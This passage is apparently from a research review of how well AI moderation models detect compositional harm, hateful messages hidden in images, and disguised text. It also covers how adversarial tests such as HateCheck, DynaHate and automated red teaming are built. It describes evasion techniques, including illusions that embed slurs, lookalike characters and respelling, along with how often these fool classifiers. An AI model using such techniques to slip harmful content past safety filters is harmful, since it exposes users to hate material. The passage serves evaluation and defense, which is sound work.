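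The contents of the harmless sets matter even more. Some of the test's harmless sets look suspicious, on purpose or by accident, such as a meat stall followed by plastic models of human organs, or collectors exchanging tickets for cash. The team included harmless sets to find out whether models would invent a sinister story. Most picture sets on a real platform are more like holiday photographs, and a model would presumably flag far fewer of them. But 1% is an assumption, and sets that are harmful only when their pictures are combined could be much rarer. At 0.1%, MiShield would catch nine of the ten harmful sets and wrongly flag about 975 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

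### How MiShield was trained

Lv and colleagues wanted a model that names the clues before it decides whether a set of pictures is safe. A more capable "teacher" model first wrote a long analysis of each set of training pictures. It listed three to five people, objects or actions in every picture, described how they relate across pictures, and drew a conclusion about the whole set. The team had this analysis compressed into three sentences, one for each step, to remove details irrelevant to safety. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write such a three-sentence analysis followed by a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

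Training raised overall accuracy from 70.6% to 91.1%. To find out which parts of the analysis mattered, the team trained versions with one part missing. Accuracy fell to 88.0% without the sentence about what is in each picture, 90.1% without the sentence on how the pictures relate, 90.4% without the overall deduction, and 90.8% without the final conclusion.

These differences are small on 574 test sets. The first amounts to 18 more errors, and the others to six, four and two, which could be luck. It is also unclear which model the team used. The text names a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, but the full score in the comparison is that of the 8-billion-parameter MiShield.

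The experiment did not include a model trained on the verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point gain came from the analyses and how much from the 2,294 labelled examples. There is some reason to doubt that the analyses helped. Xu and colleagues' meme model got 72.0% of the hateful memes test right when trained to explain first and then decide, compared with 75.6% when trained only on the labels. Explanations helped only when the model learned them in a separate, earlier stage.

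MiShield still flags some harmless combinations and misses some harmful ones. It mistook the meat stall and the plastic organs for a trade in human body parts, and it interpreted pictures that the annotators read as drug packaging as showing someone weighing sweets. Annotators who checked 200 of its outputs agreed with 88.0% of the verdicts and found 84.5% of the analyses reasonable.

### How far the picture-set results carry over

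Because they are scripted, these sets are unlike most real posts. Each harmful set has one intended meaning, and every picture contributes to it. A real post might mix two relevant pictures with eight irrelevant ones, which would make it harder to judge, or come with a caption and an account history, which would make it easier. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* warns that its generated material may not match what people post.

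The labels probably favour the three general models, because a set was initially labelled harmful if all three classified it that way, and the same models were then tested against the labels. The human review limits this advantage but may not remove it, since the annotators could still have dropped sets whose meaning was too obscure to agree on, and those might also be the hardest for software.

MiShield has an advantage because its test sets were produced in the same way as its training sets. To check this, the team kept some categories of harm out of the training data. On those categories, MiShield scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 84.7%. The lead shrank from more than six percentage points to two, so a good part of MiShield's success seems to depend on having seen similar cases. MiShield can still judge single pictures, scoring about as well as the general models on two outside collections.

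OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since this test. Platforms would now choose those before GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they may score higher. The scores for the commercial services and small open models are probably a better guide to how well the systems that platforms can afford to run on every post would perform.

### Videos whose scenes are harmless one by one

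In *Distributed Implicit Harm* (September 2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested more than 30 models on videos in which harm comes either from the order of harmless scenes or from harmless pictures combined with harmless sound. Their dataset has 9,725 short generated videos. As with the picture sets, one program planned the scenes, another checked that each part was harmless, and a third checked that the whole video was harmful. People then reviewed all the videos and removed 4.75%.

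This team also tested whether the parts are harmless, which most studies of this kind leave to their annotators. Twenty volunteers judged a sample of 144 videos. One group watched the whole videos and labeled 94% to 98% of the harmful ones as harmful. Another group saw only the separate parts, in shuffled order, and labeled 2.5% to 6% of them as harmful. So these videos fit the definition of compositional harm, and ordinary viewers easily see the harm.

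The models mostly did not catch videos whose harm came from the order of scenes. The table gives the share of these videos they caught, first with a general request to moderate the video and then with a written list of forbidden categories and their definitions. The real videos come from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

| Model | Generated, no policy | Generated, with policy | Real, no policy | Real, with policy |
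|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 44% | 33% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 38% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 15% | 13% | 19% |

These models passed about 96% or more of the harmless videos, so they leaned heavily towards leaving videos up. A written policy more than doubled the share of generated videos that Gemini caught but barely changed the share of real ones. Sound did not help much either. On real videos that combine picture and sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 18% without the policy and 36% with it.

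The real videos are the most valuable part of this study because they show that people do post such material and that models miss it in real videos too. However, only 178 of them are harmful, and the team picked those by hand because they fit the definition, so they can't be used to estimate how common such videos are.

The scoring rule makes sense for measuring understanding, but it understates the share of harmful videos the models would catch on a platform. A catch counted only if another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged that the explanation was right as well as the verdict. If a model flagged a racist video because it misread one scene as violent, that counted as a miss, although a platform would still have stopped the video.

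This probably explains part of the gap between GPT-5.4's 76% on picture sets and its 11% on videos. GPT-5.4 also had a role in labelling the picture sets, which may explain some of the gap, and video could be harder. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much each cause contributes.

As with MiShield, training on similar examples helped a lot. After Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained versions of the open model Qwen3.5 on their generated videos, the larger versions caught over 60 percentage points more of the harmful ones and were no less accurate on harmless ones. They also caught far more of the real videos, which is stronger evidence than MiShield's results that the training carries over to material from another source. Asking untrained models to reason step by step about how the parts relate helped only modestly.

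A more recent dataset consists entirely of real videos, but few of them test combinations of harmless parts. *Beyond the Explicit* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,110 short videos from six platforms, including Douyin, Instagram and Telegram. The open model Qwen3-VL judged 74.3% of the test videos correctly without special adaptation. The team's system, which has the same model reason in two rounds and provides it with descriptions of the sound, judged 91.1% correctly.

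Only 566 of the 3,190 harmful videos belong to the category that the team designed for implicit harm, which covers videos that promote bad values. Most of the others show things like violence, pornography or misinformation. A much older kind of model that read only transcripts of the speech scored 78.9%, higher than Qwen3-VL scored when it was also given the pictures, so the words alone were enough to make a good guess about many of these videos. The 91.1% is a respectable score for moderating short videos in general, but it is weak evidence of how well a model detects harm that no single part contains.

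### Seeing the parts without judging the whole

A model could miss a harmful combination because it fails to detect one of the parts, or because it detects every part but fails to infer that they are harmful together. Sharper images would help only with the first problem.

The second problem seems to be more common. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave three models between 2 and 64 still frames from each video. Accuracy rose sharply up to about eight frames, and beyond that no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.7 percentage points. Raising the resolution above 480 lines made no measurable difference either. The models evidently had enough visual information but still failed to detect the harm.

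*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three vision-language models on 60 pairs of inputs that differ in the picture, with one safe and one unsafe version. The models answered one question about what the picture shows and another about whether the situation is safe. They got the first right for 48 to 51 pairs, but gave the correct safety verdict for both versions in only 15 to 28. Random guessing would get both verdicts right for about 15 pairs. The models called an unsafe picture safe 78 times, and in 61 of those cases the same model had described the hazard correctly.

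Some of these failures may result from the choice of threshold. The study counted a picture as judged "safe" if the model put the probability that it was safe above one half. Yet the probabilities ranked the pictures fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.83. A platform that set a higher threshold for safety would catch more of the unsafe pictures, but it would also wrongly flag more safe ones.

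A good score can also mislead if the test can be solved from one part alone. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes two ways this happens in tests that pair a picture with a user's request. If each picture always has the same label, a model can learn which pictures are bad. If the harmful and harmless requests come with identical pictures, it can judge only the words. To rule out both, the researchers paired each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with each of two requests, one to describe something and one to do something. Only the hazardous scene with the request to act is unsafe. A rule that uses only the picture or only the words can rank that combination first in at most half of the groups of four. A small classifier that read the model's internal state did so in 95.8%.

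So the model represents the relevant information from both parts, which agrees with the finding that models describe hazards they fail to judge. But the control is less strict than the four posts about skunks and deserts, because each group has one unsafe case, which a system could find by adding a score for the scene to a score for the request.

Few of the published scores come with a check of this kind. For example, Guan and colleagues trained a fairly simple detector on pairs of pictures and captions, many of them harmless separately, and it reached an AUROC of 0.99, far above any score in the Hateful Memes competition. If models given only the picture or only the caption did much worse on the same pairs, that would be strong evidence that the detector combines the two parts.

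## Experiments with altered text and messages hidden in images

Models often miss a harmful combination even though they detect every part of it. Disguised content usually evades them at an earlier step, because they don't detect the harmful word or symbol itself. Researchers studying these adversarial inputs have to measure both how much the software misses and how much people still understand.

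Early research on fooling image classifiers mostly studied pixel changes too small for people to notice. In 2023, *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* examined the drastic, visible changes that people make to get forbidden pictures past a filter. It tested 33 existing models on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, altered in ways that kept the original content recognisable. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because those models are several generations old and ImageNet's everyday subjects are only stand-ins for harmful content. Later teams have worked with actual slurs, threats and hate symbols.

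### Hateful messages inside ordinary scenes

Image generators can produce optical illusions in which an ordinary scene also forms a word or symbol. In a well-known harmless example, the clothes of a crowd on a city street at night spell "OBEY" when the picture is seen from a distance or at a small size. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have also made and shared many such pictures with antisemitic and neo-Nazi symbols.

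To test whether moderation software catches hateful messages hidden in images, the team had an image generator combine 62 such messages (23 slurs and 39 pictures of hate symbols) with 30 ordinary scenes. Three team members then judged by majority vote whether the message was visible in each of the 1,860 results. They saw it at once in 1,031 pictures, needed a blurred or shrunken copy to see it in 540, and could not make it out in 289. The test used the 1,571 pictures with a readable message. The three team members knew which messages to look for, so an ordinary viewer would probably notice fewer.

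The team gave these pictures to six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models. For comparison, it also tested the 62 messages without any scene around them. The table shows the share that each of eight systems flagged. Q16 is an open classifier for unsafe images, and the safety checker comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| System | Slurs, plain | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, plain | Symbols, hidden |
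|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Microsoft's image service | 0% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 22% | under 1% | 44% | under 1% |
| Safety checker | 65% | 3% | 23% | 4% |
| Q16 | 70% | 21% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2% | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 2 | 87% | 3% | 90% | 4% |

GPT-4o is the clearest example, flagging all 62 plain messages but almost none of the hidden ones. Even in pictures where the annotators had seen the message at once, it flagged only 5% of the slurs and 4% of the symbols.

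The results for the commercial services are harder to interpret because these services also missed most of the plain messages. OpenAI's service flagged one of the 23 plain slurs and one of the 39 plain symbols, so its poor score on the illusions doesn't show that the disguise made much difference.

The best vision-language model on the illusions was LLaVA-Next, an older open model. When instructed to reason step by step, it flagged 10% of the hidden slurs and 9% of the hidden symbols. Most of these correct verdicts look like guesses, because when the team asked it to name the hidden message, it was right for only 1.5% of the slurs and 0.2% of the symbols.

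### Why the models miss the hidden message

A model could fail this test because it lacks information about a symbol's hateful meaning, or because a safety rule stops it from mentioning the symbol. GPT-4o's perfect score on plain messages already makes both explanations unlikely. Qu and colleagues also made 260 illusions that each contain a single digit from 0 to 9. Digits aren't offensive, but the best model, Gemini 2, correctly identified the digit in only 9.5% of these illusions.

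The team attributes the failures to the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. All the open systems it examined use an encoder of the same general design, and many use one called CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. Captions mostly describe the obvious subject of a picture, so they provided little training in recognizing large patterns that run across a scene. In the team's analysis, CLIP produced similar numbers for illusions with the same scene, whichever message they contained.

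The results of a blurring test support this explanation. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves the large pattern, much as distance does for a human viewer. After the team blurred the pictures and increased their contrast, GPT-4o flagged 70% of them, up from 3%, and Q16 flagged 82%, up from 21%. The models could evidently recognise the messages once the fine detail was gone. The explanation is less certain for closed models such as GPT-4o because their encoders are not public.

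These figures come from hateful pictures only, and a filter that makes hidden shapes easier to see could also make harmless pictures look suspicious. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, tested this by mixing the same hateful illusions with harmless ones that contain digits. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful pictures caught and the share of harmless pictures passed. Guessing gives 50%, and rules based on a single filter reached about 60% at most. Some of these rules caught more hateful pictures than before, but they also flagged more harmless ones.

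Their own system makes seven versions of each picture, learns which versions to rely on for that picture, and compares them with a library of known slurs and symbols. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. In a test set of 1,170 pictures, it missed 41 hateful illusions and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the system depends on having the message in its library, and it did worse on unfamiliar families of symbols. All the harmless test pictures were illusions with digits, so it is unclear how many ordinary photographs the system would flag.

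### Hidden words that complete a sentence

Some posts combine harmless parts and also disguise one of them. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CamHarmTI, a collection of more than 4,500 such posts. Each post pairs a caption that breaks no rules on its own with a picture containing a hidden word and a visible sentence from which that word is missing. In one example, the people and objects in a family beach scene form a short word that turns a pleasant post into encouragement of suicide.

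The posts hide words in three ways. Objects such as shells or leaves are arranged into letters, slightly darker areas form the letters, or the positions of people, hair and other parts of the scene form them. The researchers tested 12 models. The four in the table read 98% to 100% of the words when the text was black on a white background. The table shows the share of hidden words these models found, along with results for people who knew there was a word to find.

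| Reader | Letters made of objects | Letters made by darkening | Letters formed by the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | 89% | 9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on such posts | 98% | 76% | 89% |
| People told to look | 97% | 98% | 96% |

The highest score by any untrained model on words formed by the scene was 2.1%. The paper's abstract gives this as GPT-4o's score, but the detailed results list it under LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model.

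The way the team chose its pictures probably lowered these scores. It ran text-recognition software on full-size and shrunken copies of each picture to measure how well the word was hidden, and it favoured pictures that hid the word well. People then checked that the words were legible. Without this selection, an attempt to hide a word would presumably fail more often.

The results fit the idea that the weakness lies in the vision encoder. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters, most of them in the language part, found 0.6% of the words formed by the scene, compared with 0.5% for the small version. Including three worked examples in the instructions barely helped the models either. The large gain in the table came from training only the vision encoder of the small version on 500 posts of each kind. This training also raised the model's share of correct verdicts on these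 posts from 31% to 88%, while its general ability with pictures stayed about the same. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved less, from 2% to 68% of the words and from 27% to 56% of the verdicts.

Training on one kind of hidden picture may not help with another, though. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, made 6,000 pictures with harmless hidden shapes and four-letter words. Without help, the same small Qwen model named 6.3% of the shapes and 2.6% of the words. The team then trained a separate small network to reconstruct the hidden pattern and pass it to Qwen, which raised these figures to about 60% and 62%. But accuracy was under 5% on shapes hidden with a different version of the same kind of tool. A simpler method, which blurs the picture to several degrees and needs no training, reached 23% on those shapes and did about as well as the trained network on the original words.

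Results also depend on what counts as success. Chen and Soydaner reported that a small vision-language model answered 98% of questions about hidden content correctly when it received seven versions of each picture, up from 17% with the original alone. But they counted an answer as correct if any of the seven versions produced it, and a moderation system could not identify which of the seven was correct. When Liu and colleagues tested the same method, at least one of the seven answers was right for 45% of their hidden shapes, but a vote among the seven gave the right answer for only 19%.

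### What people notice

The table's 96% figure for words formed by the scene comes from four people who each examined 100 such posts, knowing that every picture contained a word. It shows that the words are legible, but not how many people would notice them while scrolling through a feed.

Li and colleagues ran a second study that comes closer to that situation. They showed 114 people six posts, two for each way of hiding the word, and asked whether each post was harmful, without mentioning hidden words. When the scene formed the word, people on phones answered "harmful" 71% of the time, and people on desktop computers did so 64% of the time. The small screen may have helped people notice the word for the same reason that shrinking a picture helps software.

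Those percentages don't measure how many people saw the word. Someone can read it and still consider the post harmless, or find the post disturbing without noticing the word. This difference seems to matter for the posts with letters made of objects. People looking for those words found 97% of them, but only 68% to 70% of the answers in the second study were "harmful". With only two posts of each kind, a different choice of posts could have changed the results considerably.

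The gap between people and models is also less clear in judging harm than in finding words. Grok 4 judged 6% of the posts with words formed by the scene to be harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8%, both far below the human figures. LLaVA-1.5-13B judged 39% harmful, although it found only 0.4% of the words. It was probably reacting to the visible sentence or flagging a lot of posts, and it might flag harmless ones too.

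Qu and colleagues' annotators also had trouble, missing the message at first glance in 356 of the 604 readable illusions with slurs, even though they knew the list. Other viewers would need a hint to find such a faint message, and moderation software can read the hint too. The illusions of greatest concern are those whose message people see immediately but software misses, which make up about two-thirds of the collection.

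Software can sometimes identify hidden images more accurately than people. Chen and Soydaner trained a version of their system on pictures that each hide one of ten possible items. It identified 85.5% of hidden pieces of clothing and 97.6% of hidden animals, compared with 74.6% and 93.0% for people in an earlier study. The two were about equal on digits. Choosing from ten known answers is much easier than searching a photograph for any possible message, but these results show that software can learn to recognize hidden shapes.

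### How a text model reads a word

Altered text creates a similar problem. Computers store each character as a number, and letters from different alphabets can look identical but have different numbers. Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together. The word "holiday" might be a single token. If someone replaces one of its letters with a lookalike from another alphabet, a reader sees the same word, but the model receives several unusual tokens.

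A text model may still work out an altered word from the rest of the sentence, or because similar spellings appeared in its training data. But it can't compare the shapes of the letters, because its input doesn't include them. It also doesn't receive the size, colour or position of words on the screen, all of which people use when they read. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) reported in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that people recognised the harm in specially formatted text more than 86% of the time, while 13 moderation systems detected it less than 1% of the time.

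### Altered Chinese characters

Chinese writing is especially easy to alter in this way because many characters consist of simpler components that can stand alone. A writer can split a character into its components or replace a component with a similar-looking symbol from another script. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this affects moderation. The researchers altered characters by rule in 980 harmful and harmless texts from three existing collections of Chinese posts, then gave the original and altered versions to 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions. Because each pair differs only in the alteration, a change in the verdict is much easier to interpret than a difference between two unrelated sets of posts.

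Across 176,916 such comparisons, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless posts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. This is a meaningful drop in performance, but much smaller than the one on hidden pictures, where the models failed almost completely.

The team also altered different parts of each post. Changing the key words, those that make a post harmful, impaired detection more than changing the surrounding words. Changing both impaired it most, raising misses by 12.5 points. The models kept 82% of their correct verdicts on the original posts when only the surrounding words changed, 77% when only the key words changed, and 68% when both did.

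Overall, the models kept 75.7% of their correct verdicts after the alterations, but their accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because the alterations also turned some wrong verdicts into right ones. On a smaller, more closely matched set of 157 posts, the models labelled only about 65% of the originals correctly. If that rate held throughout, the alterations would have changed about 16% of all verdicts from right to wrong and about 11% from wrong to right. Many of these posts are probably borderline, so almost any change in wording could change the verdict.

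People also disagreed about the posts. Two annotators labelled every post separately, and their agreement was only fair before they settled their differences. However, when two people were shown 572 altered characters without any context, they identified the original character 99% of the time. This shows that readers can recognise the altered characters, but it doesn't measure how easily they can read a whole post written this way.

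The increase in misses may also understate the effect on cleanly written posts. The three source collections already contained some disguised writing, which the team left in the "original" versions. Where the models already performed poorly on the originals, further alteration could add fewer misses.

Wang and colleagues also gave ten of the models pictures of the text, which restored the shapes of the letters. On the smaller set, the models then kept 81% of their correct verdicts when the posts contained foreign lookalikes, up from 76% with text. They did worse with split characters, keeping 78% instead of 84%. The comparison is not exact, because two of the 12 models couldn't process pictures. Warning the models about altered characters helped by only one or two points.

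Each model also had to write down what it read and what it thought the writer meant. Depending on how strictly the team compared these answers with the original, the first error was misreading the characters in 17% to 34% of responses and failing to recover the message in another 10% to 15%. In 27% to 39%, the model recovered the message well enough but gave the wrong verdict. Improving how models read the text would therefore fix only some of the errors.

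### Respelled words and words drawn with characters

English hate-speech detectors have a longer record of trouble with respelling. *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) found that up to 86.8% of hateful tweets from 2014–15, once altered, escaped detection tools from around 2019. However, respellings that an earlier team had published no longer worked on one of those tools. *HateBench* (2025) better reflects recent conditions. It tested eight detectors on 7,838 samples written by language models and found that the detectors performed poorly on text deliberately altered to fool them.

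A best-case figure such as 86.8% measures what a determined person can achieve by choosing the most effective alteration. SinoGlyphBench altered characters by rule, whether or not the change fooled any model, so its 6.1 points are closer to the effect of a typical alteration. The older detectors were also far smaller than today's language models and had been trained on much less unusual spelling. The selection of alterations and the older detectors would both make the older results look worse, and it is unclear from these studies which mattered more. Engineers can also repair a detector by training it on altered text.

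People can also draw large letters out of many small characters. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes*, Hua and West (2026) showed eight vision-language models pictures of harmful English and Chinese words drawn this way, at ten sizes. The models detected 45% of the words drawn with solid blocks but only 6% of those drawn with small, readable English words. They apparently read the small words and missed the large one.

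Shrinking the picture often made detection easier, as it does with illusions. Detection fell significantly as pictures got larger in 37 of the 62 usable combinations of model and drawing style, and it never rose significantly. But Hua and West asked the models what emotion each picture expressed, not whether it broke any rules, and counted "negative" as a detection. A model that read a slur but called the picture neutral would be counted as missing it, and a model that found the picture unpleasant for some other reason would be counted as detecting it. The differences between drawing styles are therefore more informative than the percentages.

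### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The studies of messages hidden in images tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which are no longer current. None of them tested newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the best recent evidence for images comes from general vision tests. The evidence on altered Chinese text is more recent, and it shows that models from the first half of 2026 still lost accuracy.

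In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Of all the models' wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception, mostly mistaking position or direction and miscounting objects. Reading text in pictures was among the easiest kinds of question for people but among the hardest for models.

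More reasoning did little to help models with vision tasks. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of one leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from high to low, its score fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on vision tasks. To get a question right, a model had to answer four versions of it correctly on every repeated attempt. On this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% on vision and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62%, so the size of the weakness varies greatly between models.

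The 73% share of visual errors is partly a result of the test's design. Kelly and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 58% of the questions came with a picture. People also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions correctly even though the team kept only those that at least three of four people had solved. Above all, the test does not measure moderation. None of its categories covers hateful illusions, and a model that miscounts mugs might still notice a large symbol in a landscape.

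Results from other vision tests are mixed on how models compare with people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 questions about pictures that people can answer easily. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how models group the elements of a picture. Grouping elements into a larger shape is close to what a viewer does with a hidden word. Most models scored between 79% and 84%, while people scored 72%, though for several of those models the margin of error extended down to the human score.

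A current model might also do better on a platform than in a test of this kind. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, but an engineer could have software shrink or blur each picture before passing it to the model. Liu and colleagues' network added only about 7 milliseconds per picture, or 5% of the small Qwen model's running time, so the added time need not be an obstacle, though false alarms could be. The most direct test would be to run current models on Qu and colleagues' illusions, mixed with harmless illusions and a large number of ordinary photographs.

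## How adversarial tests of moderation are built and what their scores mean

Researchers usually test moderation software for weaknesses in one of three ways. They write short cases that each check one ability, pay people to fool a live model, or have another model search for failures. A score of 95% means something different with each method, and it never means that the software would catch 95% of the harmful posts on a platform.

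### Short cases that each check one ability

Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck in 2021, and many later tests of this type follow its pattern. It divides hate-speech detection into 29 abilities, or functions, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 NGO workers. Eighteen cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats and slurs, and 11 cover harmless text that looks similar. One of those 11 is negation. A sentence that calls a group of people dangerous is hateful, but the same sentence with "not" added is harmless, and a detector that reacts to single words will flag both.

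Such cases take little work to produce, because a researcher can write one sentence with a blank for the name of a group and then fill in many names. HateCheck has 3,728 cases, of which 69% are hateful, so a system that flagged everything would be 69% accurate. The best of the four systems in the original test, Google's free toxicity classifier Perspective, was 77% accurate. It caught 90% of the hateful cases but passed only 48% of the harmless ones.

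Results for single functions are more informative. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports them for three older language models. The models wrongly flagged 77% to 94% of the cases that quote hate speech to oppose it. On negation, Llama-3 was wrong 37% of the time and Flan-T5 22%.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Checking the cases takes the most work. For *SEAHateCheck*, three native speakers reviewed each of 16,415 cases, and the team kept the 13,579 that all three agreed on and found no fault with. The team also had a language model write 19,802 more natural-sounding cases, but people checked only 400 of those.

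Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to memes in *FBHM*. They made 500 memes covering 25 functions, then produced ten versions of each by changing only the group it refers to. If a model catches a meme about one group and misses the same meme about another, the group must be the reason. Two-thirds of the 5,000 memes are hateful, so accuracy is misleading here too. The team therefore also reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes. The first two rows of the table are calculated for comparison.

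| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every meme | 67% | 40 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | about 49 |
| Pixtral | 65% | 42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55% | 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 50 |

Pixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, has the highest accuracy of the three models, but only because it labeled almost every meme hateful. GPT-5-mini did barely better than chance, although it had a macro-F1 of 74 on the Hateful Memes test. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial patterns in the older test sets. They may be right, but they also chose functions that current models consistently mishandle, so the low scores don't measure how often these models fail on ordinary memes.

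Training a small adjustment to Qwen3-VL-8B on 50 of the 500 memes, each in ten versions, raised its macro-F1 from 46 to 73. Such a large gain from so few memes suggests that the model had scored poorly partly because it was unfamiliar with this set. However, *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) found that models trained on HateCheck cases adapted too closely to the test and got worse at detecting hate speech in ordinary datasets.

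### People against a live model

A functional test can only include weaknesses that its makers have thought of. In adversarial data collection, people find other weaknesses by writing entries to try to fool a live model. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Learning from the Worst* to create the DynaHate dataset. They started with a classifier trained on 11 existing datasets. Annotators typed in hateful or harmless entries and saw at once whether the classifier got them right. Other annotators checked the labels, and the team retrained the classifier on the new entries. Annotators then tried to fool the retrained version in the next round.

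In the first round, the annotators used their own ideas. In later rounds, the team gave them a list of known weaknesses, asked them to take inspiration from real hate sites, and assigned each a target group. Half of the later entries were small rewrites meant to turn a hateful text into a harmless one, or the reverse.

After four rounds there were 41,255 entries. The share that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last. This drop probably understates the classifier's improvement, since the annotators also became more skilled. The classifier from the last round scored 95% on HateCheck, a fixed list of test cases, compared with 60% for the first one. It still misjudged more than a quarter of the entries people wrote to fool it.

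The 95% is also only partly independent evidence, because the list of known weaknesses resembled HateCheck's functions and 21 entries differed from HateCheck cases only in capitalization and punctuation.

This method is expensive. The project employed 20 trained annotators for four months at £16 an hour, plus experts to settle disputes. Its results also depend on who the annotators are. The classifier did substantially worse on entries from annotators who had not contributed to its training data, so Vidgen and colleagues took about half of each test set from such annotators.

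For *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) made a German dataset of 10,996 examples. Seven annotators worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round. To reduce the labour, the team translated entries from DynaHate and had people check those that fooled the German classifier.

It also ran the classifier on a million sentences from German newspapers, which rarely contain hate speech. The classifier flagged 8,056 of them, or 0.8%. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with the ones it was most confident about, and found only 48 hateful. In the next round, 31% of the new entries people wrote to fool the retrained classifier succeeded. That error rate is dozens of times higher than the rate of wrong flags on newspaper sentences.

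### Software that searches for failures

A model can write test cases faster than people can, but it tends to repeat kinds of failure that are already known. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, measured how well software can find new kinds. They used forum comments labelled for five kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. In each experiment, they set one kind aside and took 25 comments that did not belong to it. A language model then proposed other kinds of toxicity and rewrote the comments to fit them. A rewritten comment counted as a discovery if Perspective passed it and it belonged to the kind set aside.

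At most about 5% of any method's comments both fooled Perspective and belonged to a new kind. A simpler rewriting program fooled Perspective with 35% to 49% of its comments, but few of those were of a new kind. The 5% figure is uncertain because the team calculated it from samples of 50, so it represents only two or three comments.

The language model that proposed the new kinds of toxicity also judged which kind each comment belonged to, and it was right on only 76% to 86% of human-labelled comments. In the experiment on attacks against identity groups, 22% of the comments were counted as fooling Perspective, and the judge's error rate was 16%. If the judge had wrongly accepted 16% of the counted comments as identity attacks, those errors would account for about 3.5 percentage points of the 22%. The count also includes any comments that lost their insult in the rewriting, which Perspective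 was right to pass.

AI companies now routinely use automated search to test their chatbots, a practice called red teaming. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes a system in which people supply the first problematic prompts and a language model writes variations. The prompts that cause a prohibited answer are the starting point for the next round. Amazon uses the same process to find harmless requests that its models wrongly refuse. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google uses Gemini models to write the attacks and judge the results.

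These searches can only count failures that the judge recognises. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) notes that earlier attack-writing models learned from the verdicts of safety classifiers. If such a classifier cannot recognise compositional harm, the search will score a successful compositional attack as unsuccessful and move away from it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the reliability of automated judges among the field's major challenges.

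### What a test of compositional harm needs

A test with both pictures and text may not require a model to combine them. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that training on text alone was enough for vision-language models to do well on several popular safety tests, because the text revealed the harm. To rule this out, people who have not seen the whole post should judge each part separately, as the volunteers did with the shuffled video parts. The testers should also give the model single parts, because if it can identify which ones come from harmful posts, the parts contain a clue.

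The test also needs harmless combinations of the same parts. The four posts about the skunk and the desert are a good pattern because each picture and each caption appears once in an insult and once in a harmless post. Zhong's shortcut was possible because the groups in the Hateful Memes test have only three of the four combinations, and it doesn't work when all four are included.

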